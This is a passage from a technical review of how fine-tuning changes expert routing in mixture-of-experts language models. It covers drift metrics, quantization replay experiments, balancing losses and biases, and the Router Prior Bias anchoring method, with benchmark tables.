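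In the toy model, the reward for selection is constant, so a chosen expert gains the same amount whether it predicted well or badly. A real expert gains only if training improves it and the router's gradient credits the improvement. In layers that renormalize over the selected experts, much of that credit depends on how the expert compares with the others selected. The toy model also contains no data, so it can't show whether a lopsided load is useful specialization or waste, and on one domain a lopsided load may be the best routing. Its threshold for $N$ experts, $a = N\gamma T$, is calculated near perfect balance and doesn't predict which experts the router ends up favoring. Time in the toy model also doesn't convert to steps of a real fine-tune, which may end before the feedback loop has gone far.

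In the same paper, small trained networks with two experts and a hard choice between them also collapsed, and a strong enough balancing loss reduced the collapse. These networks also had regions in which an expert that lost all its tokens stayed unused, which the smooth equation doesn't describe. Hernanz found that Muon almost removed the link between an expert's load and the size of its updates, and expected this to weaken the feedback loop. The first MoE layer became harder to balance anyway because of the shared direction in its inputs, so lopsided routing can arise without this feedback.

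### Three claims about a rarely selected expert

People often say that an expert outside the fine-tuning domain "stays as it was". This can mean that its weights are unchanged, that it computes the same function, or that the model behaves as before on inputs that used to rely on it. Each claim needs different evidence.

An expert's weights stay exactly the same during fine-tuning if the developer freezes them, or if no token selects the expert and the training software skips it. Comparing the weights from before and after fine-tuning shows whether they changed. The weights of an unfrozen expert that processed 10,000 tokens will differ, although the change may be small.

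An expert's function is the map from a hidden state to the expert's output. It stays the same if the expert's weights don't change. When the weights do change, the function may still be almost the same for most hidden states but quite different for hidden states like those from the fine-tuning text, so a claim about whether the function changed has to specify the inputs. A researcher can test such a claim for general text by storing the pretrained model's hidden states on that text, passing them through the old and new versions of the expert, and comparing the outputs.

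The model's behaviour can change even if an expert's weights do not. For the behaviour to stay the same, the same hidden state has to reach the layer, the router has to select the same expert with about the same gate weight, the other selected experts have to contribute what they did before, and the later layers have to process the result in the same way. Suppose that a safety-trained model refuses harmful requests partly through one expert in layer 10, and that a developer fine-tunes the model on contracts. The hidden state of a harmful request now reaches layer 10 slightly shifted, so the router picks another expert, and the model may answer the request even though the first expert is unchanged. That expert still holds the knowledge or habit, and a change in routing could bring it back, which matters for unlearning even when the developer holds the router fixed.

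A behaviour can also survive a large change in one expert, because several experts may do overlapping work. A researcher can separate some of these causes by running the fine-tuned model on the original requests while forcing it to use the experts that the pretrained model selected. If the refusals return, the fine-tune had changed which experts were selected. If they don't, the cause lies in the weights, the gate weights or the hidden states.

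## Measurements of expert use before and after fine-tuning

To see whether fine-tuning changed a model's routing, researchers run the same text through the model before and after training and record which experts each router selects. They fix the text in advance because a fine-tuned model writes differently from its base model, and different text is routed differently even within the same model. Papers compute different metrics from these records, which accounts for some of the disagreement about how far routing drifts.

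### Ways to measure drift

The simplest measure is expert load, which describes the text as a whole and doesn't record which token went where.

Top-k overlap works token by token. If $A$ is the set of experts that a token selected before training and $B$ the set afterwards,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{Jaccard distance} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

When a model that selects eight experts per token swaps one of them, the Jaccard distance between the old and new selections is 2/9, or 0.22. In a model that selects six, the same swap gives 2/7, or 0.29, so the second model seems to drift more. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reporting swaps per token, which is $k$ times the fraction of selections that changed. The correction reversed the order of two of the models in the paper's comparison.

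Overlap ignores gate weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities that the router gives a token before training ($p$) and after it ($q$):

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the routing distributions before and after fine-tuning are the same. Suppose a layer runs two of four experts, and fine-tuning changes a token's probabilities from (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10) to (0.65, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10). The same two experts run, so the overlap is 100%, but the KL divergence is 0.08 and the second expert's gate weight has halved.

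*Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, to compare how a model routes different languages. It first averages the routing probabilities over all the tokens of a language, so the result is closer to a comparison of expert loads than of individual tokens' routes.

Another way to measure expert use is to count how often each pair of experts runs for the same token. Using these counts as link strengths gives a network of experts. Groups with strong links among their members and weak links to other experts are called co-activation communities.

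A small example shows how differently the measures can behave. Take a layer with four experts, A to D, that runs two per token, and a text of four tokens. Before fine-tuning, tokens 1 and 2 go to A and B, and tokens 3 and 4 go to C and D. Here are three things that fine-tuning could do:

| Routes after fine-tuning | Load of each expert | Top-2 overlap | Experts that run together |
|---|---|---|---|
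| Tokens 1 and 2 to C and D, tokens 3 and 4 to A and B | 25%, as before | 0% | A with B, C with D, as before |
| Tokens 1 and 2 to A and C, tokens 3 and 4 to B and D | 25%, as before | 50% | A with C, B with D |
| Same experts as before, with different gate weights | 25%, as before | 100% | As before |

In the first row every token has changed both of its experts, yet the loads and the communities are exactly what they were. Identical loads therefore don't show that routes stayed the same. The opposite inference does work. Writing $f_i$ for the load of expert $i$, averaged over the same tokens,

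$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| f_i^{\text{after}} - f_i^{\text{before}} \right| \;\le\; 1 - \text{average overlap}$$

If the loads in a layer shift by 5% on the left-hand measure, at least 5% of the selections changed. A study that reports only loads therefore gives a lower bound on drift but no upper bound.

### How concentrated routing already is

Manzoni (2026), in *MoE-Sieve*, measured how unevenly three open models use their experts before any tuning, by passing ten datasets through each of them once. The datasets included text-to-SQL questions, school mathematics, Python problems and Wikipedia articles. These are the averages over the ten:

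| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Selections going to the busiest quarter of experts | Experts with less than half an even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | 4 | 37.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 64 | 6 | 2 | 42.6% | 11.0% |

Under even routing, the busiest quarter of experts would get 25%. Manzoni calls the experts in the last column cold, but the threshold is high enough that a "cold" expert in OLMoE may still process up to 6.25% of tokens, or 625,000 in a fine-tuning set of 10 million. Many of these experts would still get a lot of training.

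Manzoni attributes the differences between the models to their shared experts, which handle general work and leave less variation for the routed experts. The order in the table fits this explanation, but three models aren't enough to establish it, since they also differ in how many experts they select and how their developers trained them.

Manzoni also added up the selections for each expert number across all layers and found the totals nearly even. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.216 for OLMoE's totals, against 0.869 within a layer. Manzoni interprets this as the balancing loss evening out an expert's total workload while leaving each layer lopsided. But chance would produce about the same totals, because expert 5 in one layer and expert 5 in the next are separate networks that share only a number. Adding up unrelated counts from OLMoE's 16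 layers shrinks their relative spread by a factor of about $\sqrt{16} = 4$, and 0.869 divided by 4 is 0.217. Qwen1.5-MoE has 24 layers, and 0.374 divided by $\sqrt{24}$ is 0.076, where Manzoni measured 0.077. Only the figures within a layer therefore help predict which experts a fine-tune will train.

Which experts are busiest depends on the kind of text. Manzoni compared the 16 busiest experts in each OLMoE layer across datasets. Between a set of Python problems and a set of general coding problems, the Jaccard index (1 minus the Jaccard distance) was 0.83, which means that 14 or 15 of the 16 experts were the same. Between the Python problems and Wikipedia text it was 0.13, close to the 0.14 expected for two sets of 16 drawn at random from 64 experts. About three quarters of the experts that Wikipedia text uses most are therefore outside the group that a coding fine-tune would use most.

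Concentration also rises with depth. On the text-to-SQL dataset, the busiest quarter of OLMoE's experts received 53% of selections in the first layer and up to 75% in later ones. The other two models showed a similar rise.

Uneven routing raises the overlap expected by chance. If routing were even, two unrelated tokens would share 12.5% of their experts. Where a quarter of the experts take 75% of the selections, two unrelated tokens that choose independently would share at least 29%. An overlap of 30% between a token's routes before and after tuning would then be hardly better than chance, and would not show that nearly a third of the old routing had survived.

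### What tuning changes

The most direct measurements come from Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned four models, from a small community-built one with six experts per layer up to Mixtral, on either 20,000 coding examples or 37,000 clinical guidelines. They froze the router and compared applying LoRA to the attention layers, the experts, or both. They measured how many of the fine-tuning tokens each expert processed before and after fine-tuning.

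They first checked how much text such a measurement needs. Loads computed on 1,000 examples or more correlated at 0.98 or higher with loads on a much larger sample. For the coding data, fewer than 100 examples were enough in every model but Mixtral. Clinical guidelines gave noisier results even though each document was about 33 times as long, presumably because the documents vary more.

Training changed the expert loads even though the router weights were frozen, so the change had to come through the hidden states. LoRA on attention changed the loads most and LoRA on the experts changed them least. Attention runs before the router in its own layer, whereas an expert can only affect the routers of later layers. In the versions that tuned only the experts, the small changes were spread across the stack, with a slight bias towards later layers.

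When fine-tuning included attention, expert use changed most in the first four and last eight of Mixtral's 32 layers, and in the first three and last five of OLMoE's 16. Wang and colleagues suggest that altered hidden states disturb one router after another, so the disruption grows through the network. That would explain the large changes in the last layers, but not why the middle layers changed less than the first ones.

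Two other papers describe a similar pattern in other settings. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) locates language-specific processing mostly in early and late layers. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction tuning of LLaMA-2-7B, which has no experts, recruited extra neurons mainly in the early and late layers. Perhaps these layers deal more with the form of the input and output, and fine-tuning mostly teaches a new form. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation for routing.

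The fine-tunes in this study were also mild, with one pass through the data at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the comparisons by layer. The Mixtral comparison used code and the OLMoE comparison used clinical text, so the larger gaps between the OLMoE versions could come from the model or the data. Because the study reports loads rather than individual routes, the true number of changed routes could be much higher.

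Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a different effect of depth in *SAME*. They added eight small LoRA experts and a router to the layers of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and trained it on a sequence of tasks. In the first layer, the router weighted the experts almost equally on every task. Ten layers in, one expert had a weight of 0.225 on the first task, compared with an even share of 0.125, and at layer 20 one had a weight of 0.242 on the seventh task. They conclude that drift is weak in early layers and grows with depth.

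However, their layer-by-layer measurements compare routing between tasks, not how much the routing of a fixed input changes during training. They also looked at only three layers of a 32-layer language model, none near the end, so they couldn't have seen a late peak like Mixtral's. Their conclusion also depends on the type of router. Nearly equal weights do mean a stable mixture in a layer that adds up all the experts, but with top-k selection, nearly equal scores are near-ties, and a small change in the scores can replace several experts at once.

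The largest drift in these studies was in time-series forecasting rather than language. In *AME-TS*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models to forecast time series and then fine-tuned them on M5, a set of daily Walmart sales records. On a fixed probe set of 1,000 series, they measured how often the top-ranked expert for each token and layer was the same as at the start of fine-tuning. In a standard model, this fraction fell from about 0.73 at the first reading to about 0.40. It must equal 1 before fine-tuning, so more than a quarter of the top choices had apparently changed by the first reading.

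Wang and colleagues also pretrained a model with a penalty that ties the experts to features of a series, such as its trend or seasonality. When they fine-tuned this model without the penalty, agreement fell only from about 0.90 to about 0.84. So routing stability during fine-tuning can depend on how the model was pretrained as well as on how it is fine-tuned.

The drop to 0.40 may overstate the change because the measure is strict. If the first and second experts trade places, it counts as a complete change, even though both may still run. The accuracy figures on M5 cover only the model with the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether drift made the standard model's forecasts worse.

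Studies of multilingual use give at least a hint that routing and performance move together. *RA-MoE* (2026) examines a Qwen1.5 model on school mathematics and finds that before tuning, Arabic, Bengali and Chinese questions use the experts quite differently from English ones. Ordinary fine-tuning narrowed the gap only modestly. A method that pulls the three languages' routing towards English narrowed it much more, and it reached a lower held-out loss than ordinary fine-tuning in the two cases tracked through training. Since the method also trains the model differently, the better result could have other causes. The evidence from *Understanding Multilingualism* is a little stronger because it includes an intervention, in which steering a language's middle-layer routing towards that of a dominant language from the same family improved performance.

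### Cases where little changes

Zhang and colleagues compared the base version of Qwen1.5-MoE with the chat version its developers fine-tuned from it. They ran 1,200 instructions through both models, 200 each of classification, code, general questions, open-ended writing, mathematics and summarization. For each instruction, they recorded the share of tokens that each expert in every layer processed, then correlated the two models' shares. The average correlation was between 0.91 and 0.94 in every category.

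Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not significantly alter which experts the model relies on. Both versions received the same instructions, so the correlation between their expert use would have been exactly 1 without drift. It was lower, so some drift did occur, but the busy experts in the base model were largely the busy ones in the chat model. Neuron activity inside the experts changed more. For each instruction, Zhang and colleagues listed the neurons that were active most often, and the lists before and after tuning had a Jaccard index of only 0.44 to 0.59. The correlation and the Jaccard index are on different scales and can't be compared directly, but both are consistent with fine-tuning that sends tokens to mostly the same experts and changes how those experts process them.

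The breadth of the data may explain the contrast with *AME-TS*. Developers usually fine-tune chat models on many kinds of instructions at once. This mixture is closer to the text used to balance the router in pretraining, and it probably causes less of the shared shift in hidden states that moves every token's routing together.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the two studies differ in the kind of data, the model, the measure and the training recipe. Zhang and colleagues worked with finished models, so they had no control over the learning rate, the length of training or whether the developers had frozen the router. Their measure can also miss routing changes, because it compares expert loads for each instruction, and these can stay similar even when the instruction's tokens swap experts. The time-series measure follows individual tokens and counts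 every change in the ranking of the top experts.

There is also some evidence against breadth as the explanation. The Qwen1.5 model in *RA-MoE* saw only narrow data, mathematics questions, yet ordinary fine-tuning changed the differences between languages only modestly. Routers may be harder to change in this model family, where four shared experts process every token. This evidence isn't decisive either, because the gap between two languages could stay about the same while both drift in the same direction.

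A cleaner test would fine-tune one base model twice, with the same number of tokens and the same settings, once on a broad instruction set and once on a single domain. It would then measure each version's top-k expert overlap with the base model, both on text from that domain and on general text. If the breadth of the training data matters, the model tuned on the single domain should drift more, especially on the general text.

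### Does a changed route cost anything?

Drift changes a model's behaviour only if the new experts do something different from the old ones. Testing this requires changing the routes while keeping everything else fixed. Sakthivel and colleagues did this while studying quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Rounding the weights causes small changes in the hidden states and router scores, so some tokens go to different experts.

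On 100 exam-style prompts, running OLMoE in 4-bit instead of its normal 16-bit precision changed an average of 0.53 of the eight experts per token, an overlap of 93.4%. Nearly all the swaps were between the eighth-ranked and ninth-ranked experts, whose scores are closest, and the top few almost never changed. The average change was 0.47 of six experts for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.80 of eight for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

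They then ran the 16-bit model again but forced it to follow the routes that the 4-bit model had taken. As a control, they also forced it to follow its own recorded routes, which reproduced the original loss to every digit that they report. The loss here is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token:

| Weights | Routes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 2.2767 |
| 16-bit | 4-bit | 2.2790 |
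| 4-bit | 4-bit | 2.3633 |

The swapped routes alone raised the loss by 0.0023, or 2.7% of the full increase of 0.0866. This raised perplexity by about 0.2%, compared with 9% for the full increase. Sakthivel and colleagues attribute the other 97.3% of the loss increase to errors in the weights, and conclude that the experts can substitute for one another.

Across 16 quantization settings, drift had a correlation of 0.91 with the increase in loss, but drift did not cause the increase, because rounding the weights causes both the drift and most of the added loss. When Sakthivel and colleagues left the routers at 16 bits and quantized everything else, drift fell by 20% and the loss rose slightly.

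This may not carry over to fine-tuning, which may swap experts in a different way. Rounding errors are small and have no shared direction, so they mostly swap experts whose scores are nearly tied. A narrow fine-tune can also replace an expert near the top of the ranking, as seems to have happened in the time-series models, and that could do far more harm than replacing the eighth-ranked expert.

An average can also hide a large effect on rare text. Suppose the changed routes had no effect on 999 tokens in 1,000, but on the last one they cut the probability of the correct word to a tenth of its former value. The loss on that token would rise by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and the average loss by 0.0023, the figure that Sakthivel and colleagues measured. Nothing suggests that this happened in OLMoE, but a refusal or a fact about an obscure drug may well depend on a handful of tokens, and average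 loss is a poor way to detect changes in so few. Sakthivel and colleagues ran the replay on one model and one set of prompts.

The table lacks a fourth row, in which the 4-bit model follows the 16-bit routes. Assigning 97.3% of the damage to the weights assumes that the effects of changing the weights and changing the routes add up. This assumption is less reliable for a fine-tuned model, because the experts that receive the domain's tokens train on them, so the new routes may be useless with the old experts but essential with the new ones. A full test would run all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new routes.

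Xie and colleagues ran a similar experiment for fine-tuning and found a larger drop in performance. They kept the experts and hidden states from after the first task and swapped in only the routers from later in the training sequence. Accuracy on the first task fell by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, although the routing overlap was still between 0.91 and 0.93. Their overlap appears to compare average expert use, not top-k sets, so it isn't directly comparable with the 93.4% in the quantization study. Still, routing that looked about 93% unchanged came with almost no drop in performance in that study and a measurable one in this experiment.

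Two points is small compared with the model's total forgetting. With Xie and colleagues' baseline method, accuracy on what seems to be the same first task (science questions) ended about 12 points lower than it was right after training on that task. They also tried the reverse experiment, freezing the experts from each later stage and retraining only the router on the first task. Accuracy did not return to its old level, so the experts themselves had lost some of their ability.

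Some of that loss came only from letter case. The second task's answers were mostly in lower case, and after training on it the model answered many science questions with "a" where the test required "A". Of the predictions with the right meaning, 70.6% counted as wrong for this reason alone.

However, a method that kept the routers stable throughout training raised average final accuracy over eight tasks from 50.6% to 61.3%, a much larger effect than 2 points. A likely reason is that routing during fine-tuning determines both which experts answer a question and which experts the next batch of data will overwrite. Swapping routers after training measures only the first effect.

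### What a comparison of two snapshots misses

These results are only indirect evidence about rarely selected experts, because most of the studies measured routing on text similar to the fine-tuning data. Those experts were already idle on such text before fine-tuning, so finding them idle afterwards doesn't show whether routing changed on the inputs that used to rely on them. Determining whether fine-tuning on code disturbed a model's handling of Wikipedia text, or of harmful requests (which the safety tests cover), requires measuring routing on those inputs.

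Even then, an average over all tokens can miss the experts in question. Suppose an OLMoE expert processes 0.5% of the tokens in some general text, and fine-tuning redirects all of them to other experts. The average number of swaps rises by only 0.005 per token and top-8 overlap falls by only 0.06 percentage points, changes too small to notice. A better measure for this purpose is retention per expert, the fraction of the tokens that selected expert $i$ before training that still select it afterwards. In this example, retention for the expert would be zero.

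Snapshots taken before and after fine-tuning also miss what happens in between. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on 10 million domain tokens over 1,000 steps, and one expert receives no tokens at first, then 5% of the tokens in each of 200 steps while the routing shifts, and then none again. That expert has trained on 100,000 tokens, but both snapshots show it as idle, so a researcher who relied on them would wrongly conclude that it had kept its pretrained weights. Comparing the weights would reveal the mistake, as would logging the loads at every step, which adds almost no computation because the model already computes the selections.

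## Training comparisons: the balancing loss kept, dropped or replaced

A developer who fine-tunes a mixture-of-experts model can keep the balancing loss that spread tokens across experts during pretraining, drop it, or replace it with something that holds the router near its pretrained behaviour. The best evidence on this choice comes from experiments that fine-tune the same model several times and change only how the router is treated. These experiments can show which version scores better, but rarely why.

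### The balancing loss on narrow text

Take a layer with 64 experts and a domain, say contract law, whose tokens go evenly to 16 of them. Each of the 16 has a load and an average probability of 1/16, so the balancing loss is

$$64 \times 16 \times \left(\frac{1}{16}\right)^2 = 4$$

where perfect balance gives 1. Sixteen experts may be the right number for contracts, but the loss treats any concentration as a fault.

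The gradient shows which scores the loss changes. With a softmax router that gives expert $i$ the probability $q_i$ on some token, and with $f_i$ for the loads, the gradient for the raw score $z_j$ on that token is, apart from a factor for averaging over the batch,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{balance}}}{\partial z_j} = q_j\left(N f_j - \sum_i N f_i\, q_i\right)$$

Suppose the router gives the 16 contract experts a probability of 0.05 each, 0.8 in total, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over the other 48. The gradient is $0.05 \times (4 - 3.2) = +0.04$ for each of the 16 and $0.0042 \times (0 - 3.2) = -0.013$ for each of the 48. Training moves scores against the gradient, so it lowers the scores of the experts that suit contracts and raises the rest. The gradient is largest when the two groups have equal total probability, and it vanishes if the 16 experts take all of it, because the softmax is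 then saturated.

Developers usually multiply the balancing loss by a small weight. With a weight of 0.001, its push on each contract expert's score is 0.00004 per token, which may be hundreds of times smaller than the push from the prediction loss. But its effect can build up over a long run because it pushes the same way on every contract token, while the prediction loss raises an expert's score on some tokens and lowers it on others. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for training in general, where a larger weight makes the loads more even but can harm task performance when the balancing gradient conflicts with specialization.

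### The balancing bias on narrow text

Some models use a bias for each expert instead of a balancing loss, and the training software adjusts these biases after every step. In fine-tuning on contracts, the usual rule lowers the biases of the 16 busy experts by 0.001 per step and raises the other 48 by the same amount. After 1,000 steps in one direction, a bias has moved by 1, which is the full range of a sigmoid score.

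Two biases moving apart cover that distance in about 500 steps. Hernanz shows that the gap then stops growing, because the idle expert receives at least as many tokens as the busy one. In his pretraining runs such gaps were only about 0.1 to 0.2, so a fine-tune of a few hundred steps could move the biases much further apart than pretraining did.

In practice the loads would probably even out sooner. If the router scores the 16 contract experts 0.3 above the others on every contract token, the biases close that gap in 150 steps by falling 0.15 for each of the 16 and rising 0.15 for each of the other 48. The 48 then begin to take contract tokens and train on them. The biases apply to all text, so on a poem or a medical question the fine-tuned model also favours the 48 over the 16 by 0.3 more than the pretrained model did.

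Freezing the biases at their pretrained values avoids this. The first step of the fine-tune then routes exactly as the pretrained model did, and the loads can become as uneven as the text makes them. The main drawback is slower training, since the other processors must wait for those with the busiest experts. Setting the biases to zero is riskier. Pretraining adjusted the router and the biases together, so if the router scores an expert highly on all text and a negative bias was holding it back, removing that bias would suddenly send the expert far more tokens.

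Freezing the router's weights doesn't freeze the biases, because the update rule changes them without any gradient. NVIDIA's *Adapting Megatron Bridge in Reinforcement Learning Frameworks*, a guide to its training software, therefore lists two settings for developers who want a stable router, one that freezes the weights and one that sets the bias update rate to 0.0. ChatLearn, a reinforcement learning toolkit, advises a lower update rate for models with a balancing bias, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Moonlight.

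### Router Prior Bias

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, ran the most complete comparison so far. They worked mainly with Moonlight-16B-A3B, starting from the base version, which has not been trained as a chat assistant. Each layer of this open model has two shared experts and 64 routed experts, six of which run for each token. The model uses sigmoid scores and a balancing bias.

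They trained all the weights on either 20,000 mathematics questions or 20,000 coding questions, with answers written by GLM-5.1. Each run made five passes through its data, or 782 steps. They repeated the main runs with three random seeds and tested every model on nine benchmarks, five times each. Three of the nine are in-domain for the mathematics fine-tune (the school problems of GSM8K, 500 harder problems called MATH-500, and LiveBench Math). The other six cover coding, science, general knowledge and reasoning, and the three coding tests among them are in-domain for the coding fine-tune.

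The first two conditions are plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on the prediction loss alone, and the same training with a balancing loss at a weight of 0.001. The third is the group's own method, Router Prior Bias, which works as follows:

1. Before training, the frozen base model reads every example. For each layer, the method records the average probability that the router gives each expert, separately for the question and the answer.
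2. It limits these averages to between a twentieth of an even share and five times an even share, and takes their logarithms.
3. During training, it adds the logarithms to the raw scores before top-k selection, after subtracting their mean. An expert that the base router gave five times an even share gets $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ more than one with exactly an even share.
4. After training, it removes these additions, and the fine-tuned router works alone.

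Unlike a balancing bias, the added numbers depend on the example and pull selection towards the old routing instead of towards even loads. The router still trains and can override them.

These are the average scores on Moonlight. Lee and colleagues list the untuned model's score on each test, and the first row for each dataset averages those scores over the same tests as the other rows:

| Fine-tuned on | Condition | In-domain score | Out-of-domain score |
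|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Untuned | 26.9 | 12.6 |
| Mathematics | Plain SFT | 29.44 | 15.65 |
| Mathematics | Balancing loss | 31.91 | 14.97 |
| Mathematics | Router Prior Bias | 45.77 | 19.53 |
| Coding | Untuned | 12.2 | 19.9 |
| Coding | Plain SFT | 28.34 | 35.83 |
| Coding | Balancing loss | 30.73 | 35.56 |
| Coding | Router Prior Bias | 41.37 | 38.70 |

Plain fine-tuning on 20,000 mathematics questions raised the mathematics score by less than 3 points. It lowered the MATH-500 score from 26.2 to 19.5 and raised the GSM8K score from 44.6 to 59.6. Fine-tuning with Router Prior Bias gave 41.9 on MATH-500 and 76.4 on GSM8K. The untuned scores are rough, since the untuned model's GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 20 points across repeated tests, but the gap between the two fine-tuned models is far larger than the variation between seeds.

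SFT with the balancing loss scored about 2.5 points higher than plain SFT on the in-domain tests for both datasets, and slightly lower on the other tests. So the claim that the loss harms fine-tuning holds here only in comparison with anchoring. The setup may also have put the loss at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues put one example in each micro-batch. If their software counted loads within each micro-batch, as most open frameworks do, the loss penalized each answer for concentrating on particular experts.

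The out-of-domain averages combine knowledge with answer format, so they can't show which one anchoring preserved, although Lee and colleagues present them as a measure of how much general capability a model retains. The untuned model scores lower on average than any of the fine-tuned ones because it had never learned to answer in the required format. On MMLU, a four-option knowledge test that they report outside the nine, random guessing would score 25% and the untuned model scored 26.4%. After the mathematics fine-tune, the scores were 13.7% with plain SFT, 12.3% with the loss and 16.3% with Router Prior Bias. A model that scores well below chance is probably failing to give an answer that the scoring script can find. After the coding fine-tune, plain SFT scored 56.3%, so the knowledge was already in the model.

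### Which part of the anchor matters

Lee and colleagues tested three other anchors, each of which adds a penalty to the training loss. Router-L2 penalizes the squared difference between the current and pretrained router weights. KL-to-base penalizes the KL divergence between the base router's recorded average probabilities and the current ones. Logit-L2 makes the same comparison using squared differences between raw scores.

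They also ran three kinds of control. Hard assignment selects experts by the recorded averages alone, so that every token of an answer goes to the same six experts, whatever the current router's scores. The shuffled controls first mix up which expert each recorded average belongs to, either among experts that often run together (the co-activation communities) or across the whole layer. Here are the average scores on all nine tests:

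| Condition | Mathematics data | Coding data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 20.25 | 33.34 |
| Balancing loss | 20.61 | 33.95 |
| Router Prior Bias | 28.27 | 39.59 |
| Router-L2 | 27.69 | 39.35 |
| KL-to-base | 27.50 | 39.27 |
| Logit-L2 | 27.24 | 39.81 |
| Hard assignment (one seed) | 24.08 | 31.54 |
| Shuffled within communities, soft | 27.23 | 38.96 |
| Shuffled within communities, hard | 18.77 | 24.87 |
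| Shuffled across the layer, hard | 3.59 | 17.96 |

The four anchors scored within about a point of one another on both datasets, and the best one on mathematics was not the best on coding. The strength of the anchor didn't matter much either. Making the Router-L2 penalty 100 times weaker changed the average score by a point or less, and Router Prior Bias kept most of its gain at half strength.

The shuffle within communities replaced 46% of the top experts in the recorded averages for mathematics and 60% for coding. With the soft version of the method, this lowered the score by only about a point, so the anchor doesn't need to identify the right individual experts. With hard assignment, the same shuffle lowered the score by 9.5 points on mathematics and 14.7 on coding.

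Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should constrain the router softly, because both pushing it towards even loads and rigidly enforcing the old routing lower performance. The advantage of a soft constraint is well supported on Moonlight, but the evidence against a rigid one is weaker. Hard assignment scored about 4 points below Router Prior Bias on mathematics and 8 below on coding, though it still beat plain SFT on mathematics. Its lower scores could come from removing the choice of expert for each token, which a frozen router still makes, or from training the experts under one routing rule and testing them under another, since Lee and colleagues remove hard assignment after training. They didn't fine-tune with a frozen router, so the experiment is no evidence against freezing.

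The shuffled controls also don't include a soft pull towards averages shuffled across the whole layer. If that had worked as well as the real anchor, the benefit would come from some general steadying effect and the old routing wouldn't matter. The experiment with the z-loss, an older penalty on large router scores that doesn't use the base model, partly addresses this. Across all twelve tests that Lee and colleagues ran, the z-loss averaged 16.3 after the mathematics fine-tune, against 18.5 for plain SFT and 25.1 for Router Prior Bias. On coding it averaged 30.1, against 36.8 and 41.5. At least this one generic way of restraining the router did harm, although the z-loss figures come from a single seed in a separate set of runs.

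### Did the anchored models keep their old routes?

Mostly they didn't. Lee and colleagues measured routing on held-out text from the fine-tuning domain, after removing the training-time additions:

| Condition | Top-6 overlap with base, mathematics | Top-6 overlap with base, coding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 0.469 | 0.482 |
| Balancing loss | 0.420 | 0.391 |
| Router Prior Bias | 0.485 | 0.481 |
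| Router-L2 | 0.480 | 0.486 |

More than half of the selections changed in every condition, and much of the remaining overlap would occur by chance. By the concentration measure in the same paper, untuned Moonlight spreads the answers in one domain over the equivalent of 16 to 18 equally busy experts per layer, so two unrelated tokens that each used six out of 18 would share a third of their experts on average.

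The balancing loss clearly moved tokens furthest from their old routes. On coding, the plain and anchored models overlapped equally with the old routes, but their in-domain scores were 13 points apart, so overlap can't explain why anchoring helped. Expert loads didn't distinguish the conditions either.

The similarity between the old and new co-activation communities did separate them. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.63 for Router Prior Bias and Router-L2 on both datasets, 0.58 to 0.59 for plain SFT and 0.54 to 0.55 with the balancing loss. However, the models with hard assignment shuffled across the layer had the highest similarity (0.64 and 0.65) and the lowest scores. Lee and colleagues therefore call the preserved communities a footprint of soft anchoring and not its cause. The measure is also weak, because random graphs with the same expert loads had similarities only 0.04 to 0.09 lower.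 Most of the apparent similarity therefore comes from the same experts being busy.

Anchoring a router's weights doesn't keep tokens on their old routes. Router-L2 penalizes changes to those weights, yet 52% of expert selections on mathematics text were new. The likely cause is that fine-tuning changed the hidden states, which it could still do through every other weight in the model. In the LoRA experiments by Wang, Li and Li, expert loads shifted for the same reason even though the router was frozen.

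Lee and colleagues suggest another explanation, that anchoring shields the experts outside a token's usual community from the fine-tuning gradient. If so, the weights of rarely selected experts would change less in an anchored fine-tune than in a plain one. They say they didn't measure this, which would only require comparing each expert's weights before and after training under both conditions. None of their tests contained harmful requests, so the results don't show whether anchoring preserves refusals.

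### Other models and other data

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more base models. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has the same arrangement of experts as Moonlight but uses softmax scores, and Qwen3-30B-A3B selects eight of 128 experts. They also fine-tuned Moonlight on about 94,000 examples from a separate mathematics collection, OpenR1-Math. The last two columns here give the difference from plain SFT, in points on the nine-test average:

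| Model | Data | Plain SFT | Balancing loss | Router Prior Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | 20,000 mathematics | 20.3 | +0.4 | +8.0 |
| Moonlight | 20,000 coding | 33.3 | +0.6 | +6.3 |
| Moonlight | 94,000 mathematics | 40.4 | −9.2 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20,000 mathematics | 57.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20,000 coding | 64.1 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (one seed) | 20,000 mathematics | 15.0 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
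| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (one seed) | 20,000 coding | 17.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

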